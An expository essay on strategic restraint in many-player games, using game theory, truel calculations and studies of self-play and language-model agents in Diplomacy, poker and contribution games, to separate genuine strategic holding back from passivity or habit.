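# Strategic restraint in AI agents: what many-player free-for-all games show

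## How free-for-all games differ from two-player contests

A free-for-all game has three or more players and no fixed teams. Examples include Diplomacy, Risk, six-handed poker and the television contest *Survivor*. A player can sometimes gain by holding back, such as by leaving a weak neighbour alone, letting two rivals weaken each other, or playing down its own strength until nobody can stop it. Strategic restraint means passing up an available gain or attack because of how one expects the other players to respond.

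Researchers have put several generations of AI agents into these games: programs that search through possible moves, agents that learn by playing against themselves, and recently large language models that bargain in ordinary English. However, most of the theory behind game-playing AI concerns two-player contests, and its central result does not hold when a third player joins.

### The two-player guarantee

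In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses cancel out, so with two players, whatever one wins the other loses. A strategy is a complete plan of play. It may be mixed, meaning the player chooses among moves at random with fixed probabilities. Every finite game has at least one Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by changing only its own.

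In a two-player zero-sum game an equilibrium strategy is also a safe strategy. The reason is the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann published in 1928 and which Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, give in this form:

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = V

Here A is the table of payoffs to the first player, and x and y are the two players' mixed strategies. The left side is the most the first player can guarantee when the opponent plays the best reply to the first player's mix. The right side is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the first player to. Both sides equal V, the value of the game, so a first player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least V on average against any opponent.

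In Rock-Paper-Scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each move a third of the time. Against an opponent who always plays Rock, it wins, draws and loses equally often, and its average result is zero against any opponent. Brown and Sandholm (2019), who use the example in their work on poker, point out that the equilibrium player therefore cannot win on average, even against constant Rock. A two-player zero-sum game can have several equilibria, but each player can compute one alone and the strategies they choose will still form an equilibrium together. An agent can thus prepare without knowing whom it will face. The programs that surpassed humans at chess, Go and two-player poker all came out of attempts to approximate such a strategy.

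### What a third player changes

With three players, equilibria still exist, but an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player using it from what the others do. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (MacQueen and Wright, 2023) shows this with a small game called Offense-Defense. Player 0 may relax or defend. Players 1 and 2 must each attack either player 0 or the other attacker. An attack on player 0 takes β points from it if it has relaxed, and nothing if it has defended. An attack on the other attacker takes β points only if that player is attacking player 0. If players 1 and 2 attack each other, the attacks cancel out.

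Suppose player 0 relaxes while players 1 and 2 attack each other. Everyone scores zero, and this is a Nash equilibrium because no player can gain by changing its action alone. If player 1 turned on player 0, it would win β there but lose β to player 2, whose attack would now land. But if players 1 and 2 both turn on player 0, each gains β and player 0 loses 2β without changing its action. Player 0 could have protected itself by defending, which always yields zero, but the equilibrium condition doesn't account for this risk because it covers only changes by one player at a time.

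A player can still work out what it could secure if all the others combined against it, which turns the game back into a two-sided contest. Paranoid search, a method for multiplayer board games, assumes that they will. Cohen-Solal (2026) notes in *Study and Improvement of Search Algorithms in Multi-Player Perfect-Information Games* that this assumption can lead to overly cautious play.

Having many equilibria also becomes a problem. In the Lemonade Stand Game, which Brown and Sandholm use as their illustration, each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from the others. Any even spacing is an equilibrium, and there are infinitely many because rotating the whole arrangement gives another. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and takes their own place in it, they will probably end up unevenly spaced. With three or more players, even a zero-sum game can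 have this problem. *Successful Nash Equilibrium Agent for a 3-Player Imperfect-Information Game* (Ganzfried, Nowak and Pinales, 2018) observes that adding a dummy third player, whose payoff makes the total zero, turns any two-player game with a coordination problem into a three-player zero-sum game with the same problem.

The effect appears at full scale in Diplomacy, a board game of conquest and shifting alliances. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent named DORA entirely by self-play (games against copies of itself). In a two-player variant on the full map, DORA beat top human players, with an average score of 78% after a statistical correction for luck. In the normal seven-player game, where an equal share is 14.3%, a single DORA scored about 11% against six copies of SearchBot, an earlier agent based on human games. A single SearchBot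 scored only 1.1% against six DORAs, so DORA's low score wasn't simply due to weakness. Two DORAs from training runs with different random seeds scored 7.5% and 3.2% when each played alone against six copies of the other. Bakhtin and colleagues infer that the runs had settled on different, incompatible equilibria. In Diplomacy, an order to support another unit's move works only if it matches that move exactly, so an agent with unfamiliar habits has trouble getting or giving help.

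An agent can still play well without the guarantee. Ganzfried and colleagues tested an exact equilibrium strategy for a simplified form of three-player poker against ten agents from a student class project. It earned more than any of them, though they were far from the strongest possible opponents. Brown and Sandholm's six-player poker program, Pluribus, beat elite professionals.

MacQueen and Wright offer a reason why self-play works in poker. Self-play is safe when a game is close to a set of separate two-player contests, and when equilibrium play in the whole game is also near equilibrium in each contest. Their experiments with Leduc poker, another simplified form of the game, suggest that self-play ends up in a region where both conditions roughly hold. Offense-Defense fails the second condition, because what player 1 can safely do to player 0 depends on what player 2 does. This kind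 of dependence is common in Diplomacy. The number of players thus seems to matter less than how much a player's dealings with one rival depend on another's behaviour, and strategic restraint is useful only where that dependence exists. Hughes and colleagues conclude that success with more than two players requires adapting to the others, including through alliances that each partner has some incentive to break.

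### Three kinds of agent

Tree search represents positions as points in a tree and moves as the branches between them. The program looks ahead, estimates how good the furthest positions are, and uses those estimates to choose its current move. One number per position is enough in a two-player game, but with more players the program needs a number for each player and an assumption about how the others choose. MaxN, the standard method, assumes that every player maximises its own payoff. Monte Carlo tree search, another family of methods, plays out many games partly at random and favours the moves that turn out well.

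If a search program spares a weak rival, it does so because of the programmer's assumption about opponents or its estimates of positions. Such behaviour can show that holding back is good play under the stated assumptions, but it is poor evidence that an agent would develop restraint on its own. The distinction between built-in and learned restraint is not perfectly clear, since modern programs, including Cohen-Solal's, often use estimates that a neural network has learned from self-play.

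Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's behaviour according to the reward it earns, and in self-play the opponents are copies or earlier versions of the agent. Brown and Sandholm's poker program began with random play. After each simulated hand, it reviewed one player's decisions, calculated how much better or worse each alternative would have done, and added the difference to a running total for that action, called its "regret". It then chose actions with high regret more often. Nobody tells such an agent to bluff or wait, so if it does either, the cause must be the reward and the other players' behaviour. Self-play therefore provides the best available evidence that competition alone can produce a behaviour.

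Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained racing drones against a varied pool of opponents, in races of up to four drones. The drones learned to block rivals and to yield when overtaking was unsafe, without being programmed to do either. The training incentives may explain why yielding looks like restraint, since a crash also ends the race for the yielding drone and the reward includes an adjustable term for closeness to other drones.

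Some learning agents also start from human play. To avoid DORA's problem, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, trained an agent called Diplodocus to maximise u − λD. Here u is the agent's expected score, D measures how far its play departs from an imitation of human players, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores of anyone who played more than two games. This training makes emergence harder to study, because a patient or treacherous move by Diplodocus may come from the human games as easily as from the reward.

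That difficulty is greatest with language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent as a model plus a harness, the code that builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of the state of play. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) presents a harness that turns the Diplomacy board into text and lists the legal orders. Using it, general-purpose models with no special training for the game made promises, schemed and betrayed one another. But these models had learned from human writing, which is full of broken alliances, so they may have been reproducing a familiar story, whereas a self-play agent would have had to discover betrayal for itself.

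Inaction by a language model is just as ambiguous. In Duffy and colleagues' trials, Mistral-Small at first ordered 58.9% of its units to stay put, and more aggressive prompts reduced this to 24.1%. The harness also entered a "hold" order whenever a model repeatedly failed to give a usable reply. An observer who saw only the board could have taken either kind of inaction for patience.

### The games

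In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player needs 18 to win. Everyone writes orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. In full-press Diplomacy, players negotiate freely before writing their orders, in public or in private, but their promises are not binding. No-press Diplomacy allows no messages, so players can signal only through their moves. Many games end without a winner, and researchers then often divide the credit in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres, so a player with twelve centres gets four times as much as a player with six.

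In multiplayer poker, each player holds private cards and bets on them, and the player with the best hand among those who have not folded wins the pot. Ganzfried and colleagues used three-player Kuhn poker, a simplified version with a four-card deck, one card per player and a single bet of one chip. Players count their results in chips over many hands.

In Risk-like games, players place troops, attack their neighbours using dice and fortify the territories they hold. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents* (Ekne, 2026), four language models played a version with time limits. The target was 65% of the territories, and turns had no step for talking. The game in *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) centres on negotiation. Four players share a map of twelve territories, and each has a secret objective to control two particular regions. They see only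 the territories that they hold or border. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages, but any deals are not binding. Agents' win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when the researchers prevented them from negotiating.

Elimination games are modeled on the television show *Survivor*. Murphy (2026) ran one such game, *Agent Island*, 999 times. In each of five rounds, language models under anonymous names talk privately, make speeches and vote one player out. The game starts with seven players, and the five who are voted out choose the winner from the remaining two, so a finalist needs the votes of players it may have helped to remove. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) includes a similar game in a collection of 22, which it sorts by what the players can see and how they can communicate. Whether there is a single winner and whether players can drop out matter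 as much for restraint.

| Game | Players | Single winner | Hidden information | Communication | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-press Diplomacy | 7 | Yes, or a draw | Orders, until all take effect | None | Yes |
| Full-press Diplomacy | 7 | Yes, or a draw | Orders and private talks | Free, not binding | Yes |
| Multiplayer poker | 3 to 6 | No, chips count | Private cards | Through bets only | Only from a hand, by folding |
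| Risk, in Ekne's version | 4 | Yes | Little, the board is open | No step for messages | Yes |
| Cooperate to Compete | 4 | Yes | Objectives and distant territory | Private, not binding | Yes |
| Agent Island | 7 | Yes | Votes and private talks | Private talks and speeches | Yes, but losers pick the winner |

Players can conceal their strength when cards are hidden or territory is distant, but on Diplomacy's open board they can conceal only their intentions. When promises aren't binding, a player has reason to build trust before breaking it. Eliminating a player usually ends its chance of revenge, which rewards a decisive attack. *Agent Island* is an exception because eliminated players vote at the end.

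When only the winner gets a prize, the other players have a reason to stop the leader, even if doing so sets them back, whereas a poker player who spends chips to hold back a rival just loses them. A single prize can also make caution worthless. In Geles and colleagues' simulated four-drone races, the policies that had trained alone crashed most often but still won the largest share of races.

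## What counts as strategic restraint

A player that leaves a neighbour alone may fear that an attack would unite the others against it, or it may have overlooked the attack altogether. Only the first is strategic restraint. An agent shows strategic restraint when it meets four conditions:

1. It could act. The rules allow the attack or claim, and the agent is able to find it and carry it out.
2. The act would improve its position if nobody reacted, meaning that the other players went on doing what they would have done anyway.
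3. It holds back because of how it expects the others to react.
4. It would act if it expected them to react differently.

The second condition excludes cases where the agent declines a move that is bad in itself. A poker player who folds a hopeless hand gives up nothing, even if the fold looks patient. Under the third condition, the other players may react either by turning on the agent or by no longer fighting each other, and the second reaction can hurt the agent just as much.

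The third and fourth conditions overlap, but the third concerns a cause inside the agent, while an observer can check the fourth by changing the situation and watching what the agent does. An agent can meet the third and fail the fourth if it has two reasons to hold back, each sufficient on its own. For example, an agent that expects retaliation but also holds back out of habit will keep holding back when it no longer expects retaliation. It therefore counts as passive. Passivity is inaction that comes from inability, habit or training and does not depend on the expected responses of others.

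Restraint can be strategic even if the agent's expectations are wrong or holding back doesn't help it. For a search program or a self-play agent, "expects" means only that the choice depends on a calculated or learned estimate of what the other players will do, and doesn't imply conscious thought.

### The three-person duel

The truel, a duel among three people, is a good test of the definition because every quantity in it can be calculated by hand. It began as a puzzle in collections of the 1930s and 1940s, and the economist Martin Shubik named it in the 1960s. In the version used here, the weakest player hits its target 1/3 of the time, the middle player 2/3 of the time, and the strongest every time. They take turns shooting in that order, with unlimited bullets, and may miss on purpose. Everyone knows the hit rates, and each player wants only to be the sole survivor.

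The truel ends in a duel, so the duels come first. Suppose a player with hit rate x shoots first against one with hit rate y, and call the first shooter's chance of winning f. It wins at once with probability x. If both players miss, they are back where they started. Ferguson, in *Choice of Weapons for the Truel*, writes this as

f = x + (1 − x)(1 − y)f, so f = x / (x + y − xy)

If the weakest player shoots first, it therefore beats the middle player with probability 3/7 and the strongest with probability 1/3. Its chance of winning is only 1/7 if the middle player shoots first, and zero if the strongest does.

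While all three players are alive, the two better shots fire at each other. The strongest can remove either rival, but the survivor will then shoot at it. The weakest would miss that shot 2/3 of the time and the middle player only 1/3 of the time, so the strongest fires at the middle player. The middle player can foresee this. It fires at the strongest because it will be dead before its next turn unless it removes the strongest immediately.

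Now the weakest player can compare its three options. If it misses on purpose, the middle player hits the strongest with probability 2/3, and the weakest then shoots first in a duel with the middle player. Otherwise the strongest kills the middle player, and the weakest shoots first in a duel with the strongest. Its chance of winning is

2/3 × 3/7 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 25/63, or 39.7%

The middle player wins 2/3 × 4/7 = 24/63 of the time (38.1%), and the strongest 1/3 × 2/3 = 14/63 (22.2%).

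If the weakest fires at the strongest, it hits 1/3 of the time, but the middle player then has the first shot in their duel. A miss leaves the weakest exactly where a deliberate miss would have left it:

1/3 × 1/7 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 59/189, or 31.2%

Firing at the middle player is worse still, because after a hit the strongest shoots next and cannot miss:

1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 25/63 = 50/189, or 26.5%

So the weakest player should fire into the air. Whether this is restraint depends on the four conditions. The first clearly holds, since the player has a loaded pistol and two targets. To check the second, suppose that the weakest hits one rival, and the other does not react for the rest of that round and wastes its shot on the eliminated player. The table compares this with what happens when the rivals react.

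| Weakest player's first shot | Chance of winning if rivals react | Chance if they carry on as before |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate miss | 75/189 (39.7%) | 75/189 (39.7%) |
| At the strongest | 59/189 (31.2%) | 77/189 (40.7%) |
| At the middle player | 50/189 (26.5%) | 71/189 (37.6%) |

If nobody reacted, the weakest player would do slightly better by shooting at the strongest than by missing. But the middle player reacts by turning its pistol on the weakest, which lowers the weakest's chances by 18/189, or 9.5 percentage points. Sparing the strongest therefore meets the second and third conditions, but sparing the middle player does not, because shooting at it would be a mistake even if nobody reacted. The weakest needs the middle player alive to shoot at the strongest.

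The fourth condition concerns what the weakest player would do if it learned that its rivals had agreed to shoot at it first. A deliberate miss would leave it no chance, because the strongest would kill it if the middle player missed. Firing at the strongest would give it a chance of 1/3 × 1/7 = 1/21, or 4.8%. It would fire, so all four conditions hold.

### How the rules and goals change the answer

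The case for missing on purpose rests on the middle player being good enough to do the work. Toral and Amengual, in *Distribution of winners in truel games*, give the exact condition for players who shoot in increasing order of skill. With hit rates a for the strongest, b for the middle player and c for the weakest, the weakest should hold its fire when

a²(1 − b)²(1 − c) − b²c − ab(1 − bc) < 0

For hit rates of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, the left side is −16/27. For hit rates of 1, 0.2 and 0.1, it is positive, and the weakest player does better by firing at the strongest (16.5%) than by missing on purpose (15.1%). The middle player probably won't eliminate the strongest alone, so the weakest has to help. Ferguson's statement that the least accurate player always fires into the ground is therefore too broad, although it is right for most combinations of reasonably good shooters.

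Dorraki, Allison and Abbott (2019), in *Truels and strategies for survival*, simulated a million truels for each combination of hit rates, with the strongest player's hit rate fixed at 1. Deliberate misses greatly enlarged the range of combinations in which the weakest player was the favourite. When the weakest player instead chose its target at random, it was the favourite only in a narrow range.

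The order of fire matters as much as skill. In a fixed order, a player who eliminates one rival gives the other the first shot in the duel that follows. If the next shooter is drawn at random each time, that penalty disappears. The weakest player then wants the strongest eliminated as soon as possible, by anyone, and has no reason to miss on purpose. Amengual and Toral's *Truels, or the survival of the weakest* analyzes this version with hit rates of 1, 0.8 and 0.5. Starting from arbitrary targets, each player in turn switches to a better one until everyone aims at their strongest opponent. The strongest player then wins 29.0% of the time, the middle player 34.8% and the weakest 36.2%.

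The weakest player is again the most likely to win, but here it fires at every opportunity. The same is true in Kilgour's *The simultaneous truel* (1971), where all players shoot at once and choose only whom to aim at. In many cases the poorest shot has the best chance of survival, simply because the others are shooting at each other. A weak player's success is therefore not evidence of restraint.

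In a variant by Ferguson, one player chooses a lower hit rate than it could have, purely because of whom the others would shoot at. The three players publicly pick their hit rates one after another, and no two may pick the same. They then fire in a random order, each aiming at the more accurate opponent. In equilibrium the first player picks 0.5, the second picks 1, and the third picks a value just below 0.5. The third player wins 5/12 of the time (41.7%). With a hit rate just below 1, it would win about 40% of the time, because the strongest player would aim at it. If the others still ignored it, it would win about 60% of the time with that hit rate.

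The strongest player does best in some settings, too. Toral and Amengual imagine a large competition in which players with hit rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 meet in random groups of three. The most accurate players win most often when the firing order is random, despite the odd results for particular trios. If the order is fixed so that the weakest player shoots first, the most frequent winners have a hit rate of about 0.57.

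Even the strongest player can gain by holding its own fire. In one example, three players have hit rates of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. The middle player shoots first, then the strongest, then the weakest, and the game ends with no winner if all three hold their fire in succession. In the usual equilibrium, the two better shots fire at each other and the strongest wins only 2% of the time. In another equilibrium, both of them hold their fire, so the weakest must shoot or the game ends with no winner. It aims at the middle player 82% of the time and at the strongest 18% of the time. If it hits the middle player, the strongest then kills the weakest and wins.

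In this second equilibrium the strongest player wins 75.3% of the time. Killing the middle player on its first turn would reduce its chance to 20%, because the weakest would then have only the strongest left to shoot at. If the weakest instead kept shooting as before, the strongest's chance would rise to 85.6%. The same rules therefore support one equilibrium in which the strongest shoots and another in which it waits. Its best choice depends on which equilibrium the others are playing, so an observer cannot tell from the rules alone whether waiting is good play.

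Whether restraint counts as strategic also depends on the players' goals. Suppose they care only about their own survival. If everyone fires into the air forever, everyone is certain to survive and nobody can do better by changing, so this peace is an equilibrium. But it fails the second condition, because the players would gain nothing by shooting a harmless rival. The players in Kilgour's simultaneous game also cared only about survival, but his rules required them to choose a target, so they kept shooting.

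*Cooperative vs. Non-Cooperative Truels* (Bossert, Brams and Kilgour, 2000) adds a small amount of hostility. Its players never miss, and they want first to survive and then to have as few surviving rivals as possible. If the number of rounds is fixed in advance, it is never a Nash equilibrium for all three to hold their fire. In a single round where everyone shoots at once, a player who expects the others to fire into the air can remove one of them at no risk. With more rounds, players have the same incentive in the last round, and anticipating this undermines peace in the earlier ones.

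An enforceable agreement changes this result when players shoot simultaneously. Peace is then in what game theorists call the core, meaning that no player or pair of players can guarantee itself a better outcome by breaking away, because anyone left out could shoot back. When players shoot in turn, the first two can agree to eliminate the third, and peace fails again.

Removing the final round has a similar effect to an agreement. If three perfect shots take turns with no limit on rounds, whoever fires first removes one rival and is then an open target for the other. With these preferences, nobody wants to begin. Each player could shoot and would like one rival fewer, but holds back because the remaining rival would shoot back. Each would shoot if that rival had run out of bullets, so this restraint meets all four conditions. The game differs from those that Bossert and colleagues studied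 only in having no final round.

### Avoiding conflict when nothing is at stake

In a truel, the players' hit rates and goals are known exactly, so researchers can calculate the reasons for each player's choices. With trained agents, they usually see only the behaviour. An early example comes from DeepMind's XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates a vast number of small games for one to three players. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues trained agents there by reinforcement learning and suspected that the agents would learn to avoid conflict where they had an alternative (*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, 2021).

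To find out, they built a two-player game with two spheres. One agent had to put either sphere on a target floor, while the other wanted one particular sphere on a different floor. Both spheres were equally far from the first agent's target floor, so its only reason to prefer one was to stay out of the other agent's way. They took 13 snapshots of the agent from successive stages of training and played every snapshot against every other in 1,000 worlds per pairing. When agents played copies of themselves, those with more training chose the uncontested sphere more often, but this did not necessarily raise their average reward in the game.

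The first condition holds because the agent could have taken the contested sphere. The second fails because the experiment deliberately placed both spheres equally close. The contested one offered no advantage even if the other agent did nothing, so the agent gave up no gain by leaving it. The equal distance allowed the experiment to measure avoidance cleanly but prevented it from measuring restraint.

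The third condition is uncertain. Each agent saw only its own goal and would have had to guess the other's from its movements. There is some sign that conflict reduced agents' rewards, because early snapshots, which did not avoid it, earned less and less against better-trained partners. Stooke and colleagues did not vary what the agent had reason to expect from a given partner, so the fourth condition is untested.

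A second XLand game, a version of Chicken in which each agent can cooperate or try to dominate, came closer to the fourth condition. As training went on, agents cooperated more with copies of themselves, but they tended to dominate snapshots from very early in training, so their behaviour depended on the partner. However, Stooke and colleagues offer a simple explanation that doesn't involve fear of a reply. Cooperation needs two capable partners, and the early snapshots weren't capable.

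In some later work, agents give up something real. Geles and colleagues trained racing drones that sometimes yield to a rival, forgoing a place they might have gained. Yielding meets the second condition if the pass would have succeeded with the rival holding its line, though the drone may just be avoiding a crash.

### Hold orders in Diplomacy

The 2025 Diplomacy study by Duffy and colleagues provides harder cases, because its players are language models that can explain themselves fluently. In its standard test, the model under evaluation always plays France, and Devstral-Small, an open model with 24 billion parameters, plays the other six countries. Each model plays 20 games of full-press Diplomacy, with three rounds of negotiation before each set of moves. Games stop in the game year 1925 if nobody has won. The score adds the years a country survives to the supply centres it holds, with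 a bonus for winning early. Fixing the country and the opponents removes much of the luck, but it limits the results to playing France against one opponent model.

Many of the models, especially the small ones, ordered more than half their units to hold. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt three times to see whether they could change this in Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-parameter model. The first rewrite set out an order of priorities, with support for the player's own attacks first, and lowered the share of hold orders from 58.9% to 45.8%. The second added that nearly every hold is a wasted turn, and the share fell to 40.8%. The third equated holding with a "0% win rate", required the model to name the centres it would capture, and compared its units to conquistadors. The share then fell to 24.1%, the largest drop of the three, and move orders rose to 66.1%.

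The rules and the board were the same under every prompt. If Mistral-Small had been holding back because of what its neighbours would do, it should have kept doing so, since the new wording gave it little reason to expect weaker opposition. (It did include one claim about reactions, that even failed moves force enemies to defend.) Most of the holding therefore looks like passivity. Duffy and colleagues suggest that one possible cause is a lack of Diplomacy strategy in the training data.

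Other evidence suggests that holding did not help. When Devstral-Small played France with the most aggressive prompt, it captured nearly twice as many supply centres as before and won nine games out of ten instead of three. A player whose restraint was well judged should have done worse when pushed to attack. But the player was not Mistral-Small, and the opponents were weak, so the results can't show that every hold was a mistake. Holding can also be useful in Diplomacy, because a unit that stays put defends its province.

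### Reluctance toward allies

A second result from the same study suggests restraint more strongly. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi-K2 were the two best players in the standard test, but the other countries regarded them very differently. Players usually grow more hostile to a country as its army grows, yet o3 kept good relations even when it was large. Duffy and colleagues suspected that these friendships had a drawback, because a player with many allies may be reluctant to take their territory. So they ran the test again without negotiation.

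Without messages, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (p = 0.021). With negotiation, the gap was 0.65 points (p = 0.79), which is no evidence of a real difference. One would expect this if alliances had been holding o3 back.

The evidence is weaker than it first appears. A clear gap in one setting and an unclear gap in another do not establish that the settings differ. The two gaps are 2.45 points apart, and the standard error of that difference, estimated from the p-values, is roughly 2.7 points, so chance could easily explain it. A smaller lead also doesn't show what o3 chose not to do. Negotiation may have helped Kimi-K2, which was good at extracting concessions with threats, more than it hampered o3.

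Even if o3 did spare its allies, we can't tell why from the scores alone. It might have expected that an attack would lose it their help and turn others against it, which would be restraint. Or it might have kept its agreements because it was trained to be agreeable. That inclination would fail the fourth condition, because it would persist even toward an ally too weak to retaliate, with no other player watching.

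Kimi-K2's own behaviour illustrates the same difficulty. In one game, it played France against an Italy run by Devstral-Small, issued ultimatums, and then invaded even though Italy had complied. In another, it played Turkey and had a defensible position, but gave way when Russia, run by o3, demanded Constantinople in return for a ceasefire. Turkey lost its last supply centre within about two game years.

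Duffy and colleagues read the contrast as a sign that the model assesses its opponents. If so, it would fit the fourth condition, since the model attacks when it expects weak resistance and yields when it expects strong resistance. But the two games also differed in country, position and date. Kimi-K2's behaviour as it accepted elimination also points toward habit. Playing Turkey, it offered its conqueror, Russia, useful information about Italy's plans. By then Russia's reaction could hardly affect Turkey's chances, so fear of that reaction is a poor explanation for the offer.

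### Payments that ignore the stakes

The most direct way to separate restraint from habit is to change the incentives and nothing else. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) did this with five production models in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*. In their game, each player can gain by keeping its money, but may forgo that gain because of what the rest of the group will do. Agents face the same kind of choice in a contest like Diplomacy, although this game has no single winner.

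Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and everyone then sees what each player put in. If the pool reaches 120, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out all their remaining units with probability p. An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round.

Each player keeps 20 units for certain if everyone pays their share, and 40(1 − p) on average if nobody pays. These amounts are equal when p is 1/2, so on average the group does best by paying nothing when the risk is lower and by paying just enough to reach the target when it is higher. At zero risk, every unit paid is lost, whatever the others do.

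The researchers first filled all six seats with copies of one model and varied p from 0 to 1. Four of the five models paid about 20 units at every positive level of risk, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Four of the five also paid when there was no risk. In an earlier experiment with the same rules, groups of people reached the target in half their games when p was 0.9 and in none when it was 0.1.

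A very cautious player might reasonably pay to avoid even a small chance of losing everything, but caution can't explain payments when the risk is zero. Generosity can't explain them either, because they help nobody. Huynh and colleagues then reworded the prompt in neutral language and added that only the player's own final cash mattered. The table gives the average total each player paid.

| Model | Standard prompt, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0 | Goal stated, p = 0.1 | Goal stated, p = 0.9 |
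|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Stating the goal removed most of the payments at zero risk, except from Grok. Neutral wording alone had not done so. But only GPT-5.6 Luna adjusted to the size of the risk in line with the incentives, paying little at low risk and a full share at high risk.

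The models did adjust to other players. In a further 1,000 games, one model played with five scripted partners. For every model except Grok, the partners' behaviour explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in what it paid across three kinds of partner, while the risk explained at most 5%. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna also stopped paying, or nearly so, once the target was safe or out of reach. But the models played only 186 of the 1,000 games optimally, and in all 186 the best play was to pay the equal share that they tended to pay anyway. Adjusting to others is therefore not enough to show a strategic motive.

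A habit can look like cunning as well as patience. Qwen3-235B usually contributed 2 units a round for nine rounds and nothing in the last. It skipped the last contribution as often when the group needed it as when the others had already covered the target, so the skipping is better explained by habit than by a shrewd attempt to profit from the other players' contributions. In all-Qwen groups, almost every player skipped the last contribution, and the groups missed the target in 98% of games.

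The five models are ones a company might deploy in large numbers, and the versions of Qwen and Grok in the experiment do not reason at length before answering. Stronger reasoners may behave differently. But inability to do the arithmetic is only part of the explanation. In separate calls, the researchers asked the models which of two plans had the higher average payoff: contributing 2 every round and reaching the target, or contributing nothing and missing it. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly and changed their answers as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game.

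## Attacking the player who is ahead

In free-for-all games, players often attack whoever is ahead. A player who expects this has a reason to turn down a gain that would put it in the lead. Skeleton Code Machine's *Solving the three-player problem*, an article on board-game design, describes the pattern in three-player war games. The two players who are behind join forces against the leader, a new leader emerges, and the cycle can repeat indefinitely. The designer Lewis Pulsipher calls this "leader bashing".

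Leader-targeting here means directing attacks, votes or refusals (of a trade, for example) at a player because that player is ahead. This motive is hard to establish because leaders attract attacks for other reasons too. In Risk, a leader holds more territory and so borders more rivals, which means it would receive more attacks even if everyone chose targets at random. It probably also got ahead by attacking other players, who may want revenge. Attacks on the weakest player are easier to distinguish from leader-targeting because they hit a different player. A clean test would give one of two equally near, strong and peaceful neighbours more victory points and check whether attacks shift towards it.

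### When stopping the leader is worth a sacrifice

The case for attacking the leader is strongest when only the winner gets anything. *Mixing Search Strategies for Multi-Player Games* (Zuckerman, Felner and Kraus, 2009) argues that a losing player in such a game should not care whether it finishes second or last. It should therefore be willing to worsen its own position to stop a leader who is about to win.

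Suppose the player in second place can either build up its own position or attack the leader, with these invented chances:

| Choice | Finishes first | Finishes second | Finishes last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build up its own position | 10% | 80% | 10% |
| Attack the leader | 20% | 30% | 50% |

If only first place counts, attacking doubles the player's chance of winning, even though the player will then finish last half the time. If second place is worth a fraction s of first place, building up yields 0.1 + 0.8s and attacking yields 0.2 + 0.3s. Attacking is then better only if s is below 0.2, so even a modest prize for second place removes the incentive to attack. Skeleton Code Machine lists such prizes among the remedies for game designers, along with hiding scores so that nobody knows who is leading.

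Rewards for size, such as the squared scoring used in Diplomacy games without a winner, can make the leader a slightly better target while giving a player little reason to sacrifice its own centres to weaken the leader. Suppose four powers survive with 14, 8, 6 and 6 supply centres. A power with six gets 36/332 of the credit, or 10.8%. Capturing a centre from the leader would raise its share to 15.4%, while capturing one from the other six-centre power would raise it to 14.7%. But if it gave up a centre to make the leader lose one, and the eight-centre power picked up both, its share would fall to 7.6%.

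A reward for survival further weakens the case for attacking the leader. The leader is usually the player best able to eliminate an attacker, so a player who mainly wants to stay in the game may do better by leaving the leader alone.

### Three ways to look ahead

MaxN assumes that every opponent maximises its own score, while Paranoid search assumes that they all try to minimise the searching player's score. The Paranoid assumption lets a program skip more branches and look further ahead in the same time.

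Zuckerman and colleagues added a third method, the directed offensive strategy. The searching player picks a target opponent and chooses the move that leaves that target with the lowest score. As in MaxN, the player assumes that each opponent tries to maximize its own score.

They illustrate it with a small game tree. Player 1 chooses branch a, b or c, and player 2 then chooses between two final positions on that branch. The three numbers for each position estimate how good it is for players 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

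| Branch | Positions player 2 can choose | Player 2's choice if it maximises its own score | Player 2's choice if it minimises player 1's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (5, 3, 2) or (7, 2, 1) | (5, 3, 2) | (5, 3, 2) |
| b | (3, 5, 2) or (6, 4, 0) | (3, 5, 2) | (3, 5, 2) |
| c | (6, 4, 0) or (2, 3, 5) | (6, 4, 0) | (2, 3, 5) |

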